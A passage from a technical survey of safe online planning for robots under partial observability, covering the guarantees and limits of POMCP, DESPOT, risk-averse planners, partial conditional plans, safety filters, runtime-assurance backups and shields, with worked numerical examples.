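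Neither planner has to list the states, because each simulation follows one state at a time and needs only a program that produces a plausible next state. The error of an average depends on the number of samples and how much they vary, not directly on the number of states. Silver and Veness planned for a version of the video game Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, far too many for a model checker that has to store an equation for each.

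### What the search theorems promise

Silver and Veness prove that, for a suitable exploration constant c, POMCP's estimate V(h) converges in probability to the true optimal value as the number of simulations N grows. The proof assumes a finite horizon and an exact belief at the root, which a finite set of particles only approximates. The theorem concerns expected reward and a single decision, and convergence requires unlimited time. They also show that the bias of the estimate shrinks in proportion to ln N / N, but the constant of proportionality may be enormous. Ye and colleagues cite a worst-case running time for this kind of search that is a tower of exponentials, e^(e^(e^...)).

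They demonstrated this with a tiny problem in which a person crossing a bridge in the dark can step forward, step back or call for rescue. A step costs 1, and a call costs 20 plus the distance from the start. There are ten positions and fewer than 180,000 plans of up to ten steps, so a program can try them all and find that walking on is best. POMCP called for rescue at the start. Once a simulation left the search tree, the simulated person called for rescue immediately, so every step forward appeared only to add to the cost of the call.

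No finite-time bound was available until *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (Kong and Indelman, 2026). Kong and Indelman explain that such a bound was hard to prove because the planner's choices depend on earlier results, so its samples are not independent and the policy that produces them keeps changing. Their Corrected-POMCP replaces the logarithm in the bonus with a power of N(h) to make the planner explore more. They show that, if every possible observation has at least some minimum probability, the error at the root is small with high probability after a given number of simulations.

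The result also extends to continuous sensor readings if similar readings are grouped together. In a test of this version, the bound after 5,000 simulations was about 2.0 at 90 per cent confidence. Each search looked only three steps ahead, over which the total reward could not exceed about 2.85, so a bound this large is of little use for choosing an action. The original POMCP still has no such bound.

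DESPOT's guarantee is for finite time and holds with high probability. Let rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, let λ be the discount factor and D the search depth, and choose any ε between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − τ over the draw of scenarios, every plan π in the tree satisfies

V(π) ≥ (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) · V̂(π) − Rmax/((1 + ε)(1 − λ)) · [ln(4/τ) + |π| · ln(K·D·|A|·|Z|)]/(εK)

where V(π) is the plan's true expected discounted reward. The last term grows with the size of the plan, which is the reason for the size penalty. A second theorem compares the plan that maximises this kind of penalised value with any other policy, including the optimal one. It adds one term for sampling luck and another, proportional to λᴰ, for rewards beyond the search depth. If a small plan is nearly optimal, a modest number of scenarios is enough to find one almost as good. If time runs out early, the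 plan's penalised value in the scenarios falls short of the best in the tree by at most the gap between the bounds at the root, provided the upper bounds are valid.

Suppose there are five actions, thirty observations, 500 scenarios, a depth of 90, λ = 0.95 and τ = 0.05. For a plan with eight or more decision points, the right-hand side of the bound is then negative for every ε, even if the plan earns the maximum reward in every scenario. Rewards can't be negative here, so the bound is trivially true. With 10,000 scenarios, a plan with ten decision points that earns the maximum in every scenario is guaranteed about 64 per cent of that maximum. DESPOT often performs well with 500 scenarios, so the bound is very pessimistic about typical cases, but good typical performance is not enough for a safety case.

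The guarantee also covers only one plan. The machine carries out the first action and then plans again with new scenarios. If each decision's bound fails with probability 0.05 independently, the chance that all of them hold over 100 decisions is 0.6 per cent. Lowering τ fixes this and loosens the bound only slightly, because τ appears only inside a logarithm. Accumulated losses are harder to deal with. If every action gives up at most 0.001 of the best achievable probability of staying safe, a thousand actions could give up all of it. The guarantee for each decision is therefore useful for the whole run only if the loss per decision, multiplied by the number of decisions, is small.

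### Bounds that hold with certainty

*Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Barenboim and Indelman, 2025) gives bounds that hold regardless of which trajectories are sampled, where a trajectory is one full sequence of states, actions and observations. The method adds up the exact probability of every simulated trajectory, then assumes the worst about everything it has not simulated to get a lower bound, and the best to get an upper bound.

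Suppose a plan's simulated trajectories have a total probability of 0.97, and those that stay safe account for 0.96. The plan's true probability of staying safe is then between 0.96 and 0.99, because the unexplored 0.03 could be entirely unsafe or entirely safe. The same reasoning bounds expected reward. If some probability drops out of the explored set at a given step, the lower bound assumes the smallest reward the machine could still receive from that step on, and the upper bound assumes the largest.

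Barenboim and Indelman state the theorem for reward. But if entering a bad state gives a reward of −1 and all other rewards are zero, the same calculation bounds the probability of an accident within the horizon. The lower bound on reward holds even if the search missed a hazard, because the method counts whatever it has not explored as an accident. The bounds are valid no matter when the search stops. They apply to one plan over a fixed number of steps, in a model with finitely many states, actions and observations. The planner also needs the actual transition and observation probabilities, while POMCP can work with any simulator.

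The same bookkeeping gives upper and lower bounds on the best value that each first action can achieve. If one action's upper bound is below another's lower bound, the planner can discard it. When only one action is left, that action must be optimal, and the planner can stop. Barenboim and Indelman also give an exploration method that is guaranteed to find the optimal value in finite time.

A finite time can still be very long. If each step has ten equally likely outcomes, a fixed plan has ten billion possible ten-step trajectories. A thousand simulations cover at most a ten-millionth of the probability, so the bounds on safety run from almost 0 to almost 1. Using the bounds to guide the search gave mixed results. On a 15-step version of Tiger, a small standard problem, the guided planner averaged a reward of 1.53, against −5.59 for POMCP. On a navigation task, POMCP did better, 68 against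 61. Barenboim and Indelman attribute this to the guided search being conservative, since it has to allow for best and worst cases.

| Result | What it bounds | What it covers | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMCP's convergence | Expected reward | One decision, given the exact belief | Unlimited |
| Corrected-POMCP | Expected reward, with high probability | One decision, over a fixed horizon | Finite |
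| DESPOT | Expected discounted reward, with high probability | One plan from the current belief | Finite |
| Deterministic bounds | Expected reward, with certainty | One plan, over a fixed horizon | Finite |
| Model check of a stored controller | Probability of failure | The whole run | Finite, before deployment |

### Hazards that no simulation meets

In the junction example, suppose that crossing has a reward of 1 and waiting has a reward of 0. One crossing in 10,000 ends in a collision, which has a penalty of 20,000. The average reward for crossing is then about 1 − 2 = −1, so the robot should wait.

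If the planner runs 1,000 simulations of crossing, the probability that none of them includes a collision is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. The planner then estimates the value of crossing as exactly 1, and the robot crosses. Raising the collision penalty to a million would not change this decision, because the penalty affects the estimate only if a simulation includes a collision. Over 10,000 such junctions, with fresh simulations each time, the robot would have about a 60 per cent chance of at least one collision.

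If a hazard occurs in about one of every 10,000 simulations, a planner needs 30,000 simulations for a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once. Silver and Veness report running hundreds of thousands of simulations per second, so a planner with a fast simulator can run enough from the root of the tree. A detailed vehicle simulator may be too slow. Nodes deeper in the tree also get fewer simulations, because each branch receives only a share of the total.

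Estimating a hazard's probability takes far more simulations than observing the hazard once. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the relative error of a plain estimate as roughly 1/√(np), where n is the number of simulations and p is the probability of the event. A 10 per cent error at p = 0.0001 therefore takes a million simulations. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) puts the number at ten billion for a one-in-a-million event and a 1 per cent error.

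Particle sets can also miss rare states, with worse consequences. A state with probability 0.0001 is missing from a set of 1,000 particles about 90 per cent of the time. Every simulation starts from a particle, so if the missing state is the one with an unlit forklift behind the shelf, further search from that set will never start there. DESPOT has a similar limit. A set of 500 scenarios misses an event with probability 0.0001 about 95 per cent of the time, and extra search time only improves the plan for the scenarios already drawn.

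The set can also degrade during a run. Silver and Veness warn of particle deprivation, in which too few particles remain consistent with what the machine has observed. They add new particles by making random changes to old ones, which can bring back a missing state but isn't guaranteed to.

Importance sampling is a better remedy when the designer knows which hazard to look for. The planner simulates the hazard more often than it really happens and gives each occurrence less weight. If the collision at the junction happens in a tenth of simulations and each one is given a weight of a thousandth, 1,000 simulations estimate its probability to within about 10 per cent, whereas plain sampling needs a million.

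The method requires explicit probabilities to compute the weights, and someone has to suspect the hazard in advance. Long simulations are also a problem, because the weights multiply from step to step. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* notes that limiting the weight at each step doesn't limit the product, so the paper smooths the weights instead.

Two papers from 2026 change the planner's objective to conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent. Suppose 10 of 1,000 particles put the robot in a collision that costs 100, and the rest cost nothing. The average cost is 1, which a good reward elsewhere could easily outweigh, but the average over the worst 50 particles is 20.

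*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies this tail average to future values at each step of the search. It proves finite-time guarantees for evaluating a given policy and for sparse sampling, a simple planner. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente, 2026) applies the tail average to the immediate cost across the belief, so existing planners need only a different cost calculation. Its guarantee includes the error from using particles.

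Both methods make a planner give more weight to dangerous states it has sampled, but neither finds a state that is missing from the sample. If none of the 1,000 particles contains the collision, even the worst 5 per cent will appear safe.

### Safety as a discounted reward

Chakraborty and colleagues turn threshold safety into a reward problem by giving a single penalty of 1 for entering a bad state. They then use one plus the expected reward in place of the probability of staying safe. Discounting by λ shrinks the penalty, so a run that enters a bad state at step T has a reward of −λᵀ.

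With λ = 0.95, an accident at step 100 has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. A route that leads to certain disaster at step 100 therefore has a discounted score of 0.994. A route that carries a 2 per cent risk at the first step (full weight) and is safe forever after has a score of 0.98, so a planner that solves this problem perfectly chooses the route that ends in disaster.

Any λ above about 0.962 ranks these two routes correctly. But even λ = 0.9999 ranks them wrongly if the disaster is more than about 39,000 steps away. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a proof that no discounted reward can represent safety exactly. For any given policy, the error vanishes as λ approaches 1, but no single λ below 1 is close enough for every policy, because another policy can always delay the accident longer.

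Moving λ closer to 1 also makes the search harder. Ye and colleagues chose a search depth of 90 because 0.95⁹⁰ is about 0.01, so later rewards hardly matter. With λ = 0.999, the corresponding depth is about 4,600. Chakraborty and colleagues kept DESPOT's default λ of 0.95 when they used it to suggest actions. Their guarantee doesn't depend on that choice, because a model checker then computes the undiscounted probability for the finished controller.

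The encoding is less of a problem for short tasks. If a manoeuvre lasts twenty steps and ends in a safe state, the planner can count accidents directly, without discounting.

### The case for planning online

An online planner searches only from beliefs that occur during a run. The kitchen robot of Wang and colleagues has more than 10²¹ possible sequences of actions and observations over twenty steps, but any one run follows only one of them, and an online planner searches twenty times, once from the robot's belief at each step. As Ye and colleagues point out, choosing an action for one belief is easier than choosing one for every belief, and the search can exploit whatever is simple about the current situation.

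More computing time also improves the answer. The gap between DESPOT's bounds at the root can only narrow as the search continues, and using more scenarios makes the tree approximate the model more closely. A stored controller doesn't improve during operation, even if the machine has computing power to spare.

Planning again at every step also gives the machine another chance to detect a hazard. A collision that has probability 0.0001 from twenty steps away may have probability 0.1 from two steps away, once the sensors have detected a warning sign. A thousand simulations are then practically certain to include it. The 90 per cent chance of missing the hazard applies to a single early decision, and it overstates the danger when warning signs are likely, but not when the hazard gives no warning. Even with a warning, the particles must include the hazard, and the machine must still have a safe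 action left when the planner finds it.

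## Experiments on planners that run out of acceptable actions

In an execution-time failure, an online planner finds no action that meets the safety requirement. This "no solution" result can mean three quite different things:

- The requirement is impossible. If each of a robot's hands hits the shelf a tenth of the time, no plan for picking up a cup keeps the collision probability below 0.05.
- The machine is in a dead end. A solution existed at the start, but an earlier action led to a belief from which nothing acceptable can follow.
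- The solver missed a solution that exists, usually because it ran out of time.

### What a failed synthesis can settle

A successful offline synthesis rules out all three, as long as the model is right. The stored table has an action for every node and observation that can occur together, and the model check has already counted the runs in which a dead end leads to an accident. But the stored action may still be a bad one. The counting controller on the coloured grid sends the robot up after three attempts even if one of the moves failed, and it gives no warning, whereas a planner that returns no action at least signals a problem.

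A failed synthesis is less informative because it doesn't show whether the requirement is impossible or the search missed a solution, but it happens before deployment, when an engineer can still add a sensor or change the requirement. Chakraborty and colleagues ran their program on five random 20 × 20 grids and found no controller with a safety probability above 0.5 for any of them. PAYNT found one for four of the five in about a hundredth of a second. No tool found one for the fifth grid, and one may not exist.

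They also tested a card game in which the player must work out which of five cards appears twice in the deck. Neither their program nor PAYNT found a controller that wins with probability above 0.5 within ten minutes, while Storm found a policy that wins with probability 0.51 in 93 seconds. When the only objective is safety, it is possible to compute an upper bound on what any policy can achieve, and this bound sometimes shows that no policy is safe enough.

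### Plans that leave out some observations

In *Online Partial Conditional Plan Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018) gave users a way to limit how often an online planner gets stuck. Safe-reachability must hold whatever the robot observes. Their earlier offline method computes a full conditional plan, with one action and, for every observation that could follow it, a further plan. A partial conditional plan leaves out some observations. If one of these occurs, the robot computes a new plan from its current belief.

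Leaving out branches saves a lot of computation because the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps. But the robot may be unable to carry on after an omitted observation, because the planner chose its action without checking that case.

The replanning probability measures this exposure. For a plan that starts at belief b with action a, it is

p_replan(plan) = Σ over covered z of Pr(z | b, a) · p_replan(sub-plan for z) + Σ over omitted z of Pr(z | b, a)

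At the last step there are no sub-plans left, so the replanning probability is just the total probability of the omitted observations.

Suppose a robot looks south and then moves. The plan covers the readings "clear" and "blocked" but not an unreadable result. The second step omits observations with a total probability of 0.05 after "clear" and 0.2 after "blocked".

| First observation | Probability | Replanning probability afterwards | Product |
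|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Blocked | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Unreadable (omitted) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Total | | | 0.175 |

This plan meets a user-set bound of 0.2, but to meet a bound of 0.1, the program would also have to cover the unreadable result. If it finds a sub-plan for that case with a replanning probability of 0.1, the total replanning probability falls to 0.085.

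Wang and colleagues prove that the probability of failure is never higher than the replanning probability. Every omitted observation counts as 1 in the sum for replanning, but in the sum for failure it counts as 1 only if no acceptable plan exists after it, and as 0 otherwise. The inequality therefore holds at the last step, and induction extends it back to the first. In the example, if replanning fails only after the omitted observations that follow "blocked", the failure probability is 0.04, well below the replanning probability of 0.175. Calculating the failure probability exactly would require checking every omitted branch for an acceptable plan, which the method is meant to avoid.

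The bound also covers the whole run, however many times the robot replans, whereas DESPOT's guarantee covers only one plan at a time. A run that never leaves its first plan reaches the goal belief, so a run can fail only if it leaves that plan, and the probability of leaving it is within the bound.

The program builds a partial plan as follows:

1. A constraint solver looks for one sequence of actions and observations that reaches the goal safely in k steps.
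2. At each step of that sequence, the program samples other observations according to their probability and builds a sub-plan for each, until the replanning probability is within the bound.
3. If it can't build one of these sub-plans, it rules out the actions that led there and asks the solver for a different sequence.
4. If the solver has none left, the program increases k, up to a fixed limit.
5. Before accepting a plan, the program checks the belief that would follow each omitted observation. It rejects the plan if any of these beliefs makes a collision too probable.

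The program also passes any allowance that a branch does not use to the remaining branches. With a bound of 0.2, the "clear" branch above uses only 0.05, so the remaining branches can have replanning probabilities of up to 0.55 without the total exceeding 0.2. This made the program two to five times faster for the lowest bounds in a kitchen with four obstacles.

### Kitchens with and without a way back

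The kitchen has 36 regions and up to seven obstacles whose positions the robot can only estimate. With seven obstacles, the model has more than 10⁸ states. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over 50 runs and stopped any test that took longer than 1,800 seconds.

With four obstacles and a bound of 0.1, the partial planner was about five times faster than computing the full plan. With five obstacles, the full offline method timed out, while the partial planner finished in about nine minutes of total computing time. Higher bounds reduced the total time further, because each plan took much less time to compute and the robot needed only slightly more plans.

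All of these runs succeeded, whatever the bound. The robot could move in four directions, so it could always back out of a region with obstacles on three sides. A solution therefore probably existed, but the offline computation timed out before finding it.

The advantage was even larger on Tag, a second standard task in which a robot chases a target that it sees only when both are in the same cell. The full method found no plan within 1,800 seconds, but with a bound of 0.1 the planner needed about 40 seconds in total and less than a second per step. These timings are from 2018, on a 3.0 GHz processor. A newer computer might compute the full plan for a fifth obstacle, but the number of branches would still grow exponentially.

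To create real dead ends, Wang and colleagues then disabled the robot's northward move. A robot that went south into a region with obstacles on the other three sides could no longer get out, so replanning failed. The success rate stayed above one minus the bound in every test. With a bound of 0.9, which guarantees only a 10 per cent success rate, at least 70 per cent of runs succeeded. The bound is pessimistic because it treats every omitted observation as fatal, although most were not.

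They repeated the test on a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which had to collect a blue can from a table without hitting a wet-floor sign or a filing cabinet. They estimated the error rates of its movements and object tracking from 100 trials of each, and again allowed it to move in only three directions.

With a bound of 0.9, the Fetch saw no obstacle to the south and went that way. Two obstacles and a wall then trapped it, and it found no further plan, though it had hit nothing. With a bound of 0.1, the plan had to cover the possibility of getting trapped. The robot went west first, saw an obstacle to the south and went west again. The way south was then clear, and even with another obstacle further on, the robot could still have escaped to the west. It reached the table and picked up the can. These runs show how the bound can affect whether the robot gets trapped, but with only one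 run described per bound, they don't measure how often a real robot does.

The lower bound worked because the planner computed more before an irreversible move. But the program selects observations to cover by their probability, so it is likely to leave out a rare observation that reveals a dead end. Wang and colleagues leave open how to prioritize the observations that matter most.

### Stopping where it is safe to stop

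The trapped Fetch could stand still, and the check on omitted observations had ensured that its belief there was safe. But that check covers only the collision probability at one moment, and doesn't establish that the machine can stay safe from then on. Staying safe is easy for a robot in a kitchen, but impossible for an aeroplane that has run out of acceptable manoeuvres.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) allows a run to end either at the goal or with the robot stopped in a "certified hold". The robot may take an irreversible action only if that action's preconditions are true. The safety argument depends on the assumption that nothing else changes between reading the sensors and starting the action, which is much more plausible for a robot working alone on the Moon than for a car at a junction.

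Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, also rely on being able to stop. Their planner requires the probability of being safe to meet a set minimum at every sampled belief. When a simulation reaches a belief that falls below this minimum, the planner deletes the action that led there from its search tree. It can therefore stop at any time with a tree containing only actions that have passed every check so far. Earlier constrained planners met their limit only on average, and only after the search had converged.

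When the planner deletes an unsafe action, it also corrects the averages higher up the tree. Suppose moving forward leads to a safe route worth 4 and an unsafe shortcut worth 10. If a quarter of the simulations took the shortcut, the average for moving forward is 5.5, which beats a safe alternative worth 5. The robot will never take the shortcut, so moving forward is worth only 4, and without the correction the planner would choose the worse action.

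Deleting actions can also leave the planner with none. Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that if the model allows arbitrarily large movement errors, as the usual Gaussian noise does, a long enough search will eventually find an unsafe belief after every action. More computing would then cause a failure during execution instead of preventing one. They limit the movement error and assume that the robot can always do nothing. For a machine that is already moving, doing nothing has its own risks, so the designer has to model it like any other action.

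### Relaxing the limit

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a planner that always has an action to return. The user sets a chance constraint, such as a failure probability of at most 0.01. Before deployment, the program trains a neural network on simulated runs. Given a belief, the network predicts a good action, the expected reward and the probability of failure. During operation, a tree search uses these predictions instead of simulating every future to the end.

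For each action, the search combines the probability p of failing immediately with the predicted probability p′ of failing later, as p + (1 − p)p′. (The full formula can also discount the later part.) A planner that chooses the best action whose estimated failure probability is within a fixed limit can run out of acceptable actions when the situation is risky or the estimates are too high.

The program therefore adjusts the limit at each belief during the search. It raises the limit slightly when the latest action's estimate exceeds it, and otherwise lowers it by a smaller amount. It then keeps the limit between the lowest and highest estimates among the actions tried. Suppose the target is 0.01 and the three actions have estimates of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.30. The fixed limit excludes all three, but the adjusted limit can't go below 0.04, so at least one action remains.

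The search uses the adjusted limit or the original target, whichever is higher, so its limit is never stricter than the user's requirement and is sometimes looser. An action can therefore pass the planner's check and still violate that requirement.

Moss and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- LightDark, in which a robot on a line must stop near the origin but can locate itself well only by first moving towards a light
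- aircraft collision avoidance, in which an aircraft changes its climb or descent to avoid an intruder without raising unnecessary alerts
- carbon storage, in which an operator decides where to drill and how fast to inject carbon dioxide underground, and any leak is a failure

The table gives the failure rate over 100 runs, followed by the average reward, with standard errors. The target failure rate was 0.01 for the first two tasks and 0.05 for carbon storage.

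| Version | LightDark | Collision avoidance | Carbon storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.01 ± 0.01; 13.07 ± 0.42 | 0.00 ± 0.00; −0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.05 ± 0.02; 2.62 ± 0.12 |
| Fixed limit | 0.66 ± 0.05; 27.47 ± 3.90 | 0.03 ± 0.02; −1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.69 ± 0.04; 6.18 ± 0.36 |
| Search without learning | 0.01 ± 0.01; 1.86 ± 0.20 | 0.32 ± 0.05; 0.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00; 6.87 ± 0.50 |
| Learned policy without search | 0.01 ± 0.01; 12.88 ± 0.46 | 0.00 ± 0.00; −0.86 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.02; 2.45 ± 0.11 |
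| Highest predicted value only | 0.72 ± 0.05; 28.00 ± 4.51 | 0.16 ± 0.04; −0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.05; 4.27 ± 0.30 |
| Lowest predicted failure only | 0.80 ± 0.04; 0.05 ± 0.04 | 0.00 ± 0.00; −1.62 ± 0.08 | 0.00 ± 0.00; 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The version with the fixed limit was far more dangerous than the version that relaxed it, failing in about two thirds of runs on two of the tasks. Moss and colleagues say this is because the fixed limit doesn't respond to the results of the planner's actions. Their selection formula suggests a more specific cause. It multiplies each action's score by 1 if the action is within the limit and by 0 if it isn't. When no action is within the limit, every score is zero, so an action with a 2 per cent chance of failure scores the same as one with a 60 per cent chance. If this is the cause, many of the failures came from having no sensible rule for this case, and a planner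 that picked the safest action might have done much better.

The learned policy, a network computed entirely before deployment, did nearly as well as the full method. Searching online clearly improved the reward only in collision avoidance, and the difference in the other two tasks was within the statistical noise. Search without learning did badly on two of the three tasks and failed in every carbon-storage run. Most of the performance therefore came from offline computation, although nobody had verified the resulting policy.

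### What 100 runs can show about a 1 per cent target

A failure rate of 0.01 over 100 runs means one failure. A planner with a true failure rate of 3 per cent would fail at most once in 100 runs about a fifth of the time. After one observed failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate is about 4.7 per cent. The LightDark result is therefore consistent with a true failure rate several times the planner's target.

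The collision avoidance runs had no failures, and the table gives an error of ± 0.00. The usual standard error formula always gives zero when there are no failures, so the ± 0.00 doesn't mean the failure rate is certain. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, three times the target. For carbon storage, five failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of around 10 per cent, twice the target.

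The same 100 runs are enough for the larger comparisons, because chance cannot plausibly explain a difference between 1 failure and 66. The experiment shows convincingly that relaxing the limit worked better than keeping this fixed limit, but not that the planner met a 1 per cent target.

Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the limit may cause deviations from the target when the predictions are approximate. Zhitnikov and Indelman say that nobody knows how far the network's error grows when real data differ from the simulations.

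Two papers from 2026 handle the problem by changing the objective. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) considers machines with full access to their true state. Its method maximises reward wherever some policy can still satisfy the constraint, and elsewhere it minimises the size of future violations. A car that can no longer avoid leaving its lane would leave it by as little as possible. Pariente builds risk into the cost and sets no separate limit, so the planner always has an action to return, but it never reports that the risk has become unacceptable.

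### Taking safety out of the search

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, argue against using one tree search for both safety and reaching the goal, because the short time steps that let a robot react quickly to danger also reduce how far ahead a search of a given depth can look. They divide the work among three controllers. One heads for the goal and another gathers information. The third, a safety filter, changes the proposed movement as little as possible while keeping a chosen fraction of the particles out of the unsafe area.

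They compared this design with two constrained tree-search planners, CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, in 100 simulations of each of two tasks. One is a version of LightDark with an unsafe area next to the light. In the other, a robot locates itself by its distance from an antenna. "Success" in the table means reaching the goal while staying safe throughout.

| Controller | LightDark: safe | LightDark: success | Antenna: safe | Antenna: success |
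|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW, time step 0.1 | 86% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| CPFT-DPW, time step 1 | 35% | 35% | not reported | not reported |
| CPFT-DPW, time step 0.1 | 79% | 56% | 99% | 0% |
| Goal controller and filter | 100% | 51% | 98% | 5% |
| Goal and information controllers, no filter | 3% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| All three controllers | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

The tree-search planners limited an expected cost based on distance from the unsafe area, rather than the probability of entering it, which may explain part of their poor performance. The rows with and without the filter give a fairer comparison. The filter made the robot safe, but without the information controller the robot usually got stuck in the antenna task. It stayed in a safe place because its position estimate was always too uncertain for it to go on.

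The filter can also run out of acceptable movements, and its guarantee holds only while some movement satisfies its conditions. Vahs and colleagues also assume that a new measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. They saw no measurement do this in their tests, but in general a measurement can reveal that the robot has been in danger for some time.

In a third task, a robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls. Its starting position is so uncertain that it would not move when the required probability of staying safe between measurements was 0.99. The researchers lowered the requirement to 0.9. A run has up to 50 measurements, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a full run is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. The robot stayed safe in 87 to 97 per cent of runs, depending on the settings, but the guarantee accounts for almost none of this.

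### Handing over to a backup

A planner that has no acceptable action can also give up control. In runtime assurance, a gate checks each action the planner proposes, and a certified backup controller takes over if the action fails the check. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) stresses that this requires a backup and a condition for switching to it, not just an alarm. A small verified controller is well suited to this role because the backup only has to keep the machine safe and can ignore the goal.

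Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a bound for this design that doesn't depend on the planner:

Pr(violation) ≤ Σₜ αₜ + η

Here αₜ is the largest probability that the gate approves at least one unsafe action at step t, and η is the remaining risk in the backup's certificate. With 1,000 decisions at αₜ = 0.00001 and η = 0.001, the bound is 0.011. An engineer can replace the planner without repeating the safety analysis.

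The gate has to approve a whole set of actions at once for this to work. A planner usually responds to a rejection by proposing another action, and repeating this until one is approved can defeat the check. Suppose every proposal is unsafe and the gate wrongly approves each with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The chance that at least one has passed is 40 per cent after ten proposals and 92 per cent after fifty.

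For a backup to prevent dead ends, the planner must also never move to a place where the backup no longer works. Wan and colleagues therefore count an action as safe only if the backup remains usable afterwards. Control engineers call the general property recursive feasibility, which means that if an acceptable plan exists now, one will still exist after the next step. *Active Sensing and Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization for Robust Target Identification* (2026) proves it for a vehicle that has plans for several possible targets and rules some out as it goes. The rest of each old plan stays valid because new information only removes targets from the list. In a partial conditional plan, the same reasoning applies only to the observations the plan covers.

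Requiring a usable backup after every action can be too cautious. Suppose a robot has to cross a railway track in three steps and its backup is to stop. Stopping on the track is unsafe, so a check that assumes the robot will stop right after its next step never lets it start. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) finds this short-sightedness in the three methods it compares. One of them, gatekeeper, reduces the problem by also choosing when to switch to the backup, so it can approve the crossing if the robot will finish before stopping.

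The backup may also share the planner's weaknesses. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a gate that uses the same faulty camera or map as the planner can fail at the same time. If no particle includes the forklift behind the shelf, a gate that checks only the particles will approve the crossing.

Even with independent sensors, a gate can approve useful actions only so often at a given risk. Wan and colleagues consider two situations that call for different safe decisions, such as a junction with and without a hidden forklift. Let δ measure how well the available evidence separates them, from 0 if it looks the same in both to 1 if it always tells them apart. A gate whose risk of approving an unsafe action is at most α can approve the useful action with probability at most α + δ when that action is safe. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the robot can cross a clear junction at most 11 per cent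 of the time, and the backup takes over otherwise. To cross more often at the same risk, the robot needs a better sensor or a position with a better view.

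## Experiments on precomputed safety limits for online planners

For almost-sure reach-avoid requirements, a program can work out before deployment in which situations the planner has acceptable actions. The online planner may then choose any action that cannot take it outside those situations, so it never runs out of acceptable actions. Researchers call the filter that enforces this restriction a shield.

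### Winning regions

Almost-sure reach-avoid depends only on which states are possible, so a program can work with the set of possible states, called the support, instead of the belief. A support is winning if some policy reaches the goal from it with probability one and never enters a bad state. A winning region is a set of winning supports.

The number of supports is finite, and it is smaller if each state produces one fixed observation, because every state in a support must then produce the latest observation. Forty states split evenly among four observations have 4 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 4,092 possible supports, compared with about a trillion if all forty produce the same observation.

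With a finite list, a program can find the largest winning region by elimination:

1. Start with every support that contains no bad state.
2. For each support, keep only the actions after which every possible next support is still on the list.
3. Delete any support from which the remaining actions cannot lead to the goal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

This method uses only a list of possible transitions, without their probabilities. It doesn't work for threshold safety, because two beliefs with the same support can carry very different risks. The program would have to evaluate beliefs instead of supports, and there are infinitely many beliefs.

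Elimination can take exponential time, so practical programs look for easy solutions first. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, encoded the search for a policy with little memory as a logical formula and gave it to a standard solver. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* repeats this kind of search to build a region of winning supports. Whenever the solver finds a winning policy, the supports it covers become extra goals for the next search. The method handles models with billions of supports. It may miss some winning supports, which makes the shield block some safe actions, but the region is safe to use at every stage.

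### How a shield removes an action

Suppose the robot is in column 4 of the top row on Sheng and colleagues' slippery grid, where a fifth of moves go one cell too far. Obstacles are in column 6 of that row and directly south of the robot. If the robot reached column 5, it could continue safely to the goal.

| Action in column 4 | Possible results | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| East | Column 5 (0.8) or the obstacle in column 6 (0.2) | Removes it |
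| South | The obstacle (0.8) or the cell beyond it (0.2) | Removes it |
| West | Column 3 (0.8) or column 2 (0.2) | Allows it |

From column 4, the robot can move west to column 3 and then east again. The eastward move overshoots to column 5 a fifth of the time and otherwise returns the robot to column 4, where it can repeat the attempt. It eventually reaches column 5 with probability one, so column 4 is winning. When the robot's position is uncertain, the shield removes every action that could cause a collision from at least one of the cells the robot might occupy.

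### Shields inside POMCP

Sheng and colleagues added shields to POMCP in two ways. A root shield restricts only the next real action. Before the search, the planner simulates each action once from every particle and removes the action if the resulting states fall outside the winning region. The other version also checks every simulated step. This gives better value estimates, because a search with only a root shield may favour an action that leads to a shortcut the shield will later block.

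The experiments also compared one shield for the whole model with a set of shields for its parts, such as the rooms of a building. The program starts with the room that contains the goal. The winning entrances to that room then serve as goals for the neighbouring rooms, and so on outwards. Working room by room takes less computation but loses some winning supports. In the grid example, a wall with a door separates columns 3 and 4, so the back-and-forth manoeuvre crosses between two rooms. Neither room's calculation finds it, and column 4 no longer counts as winning.

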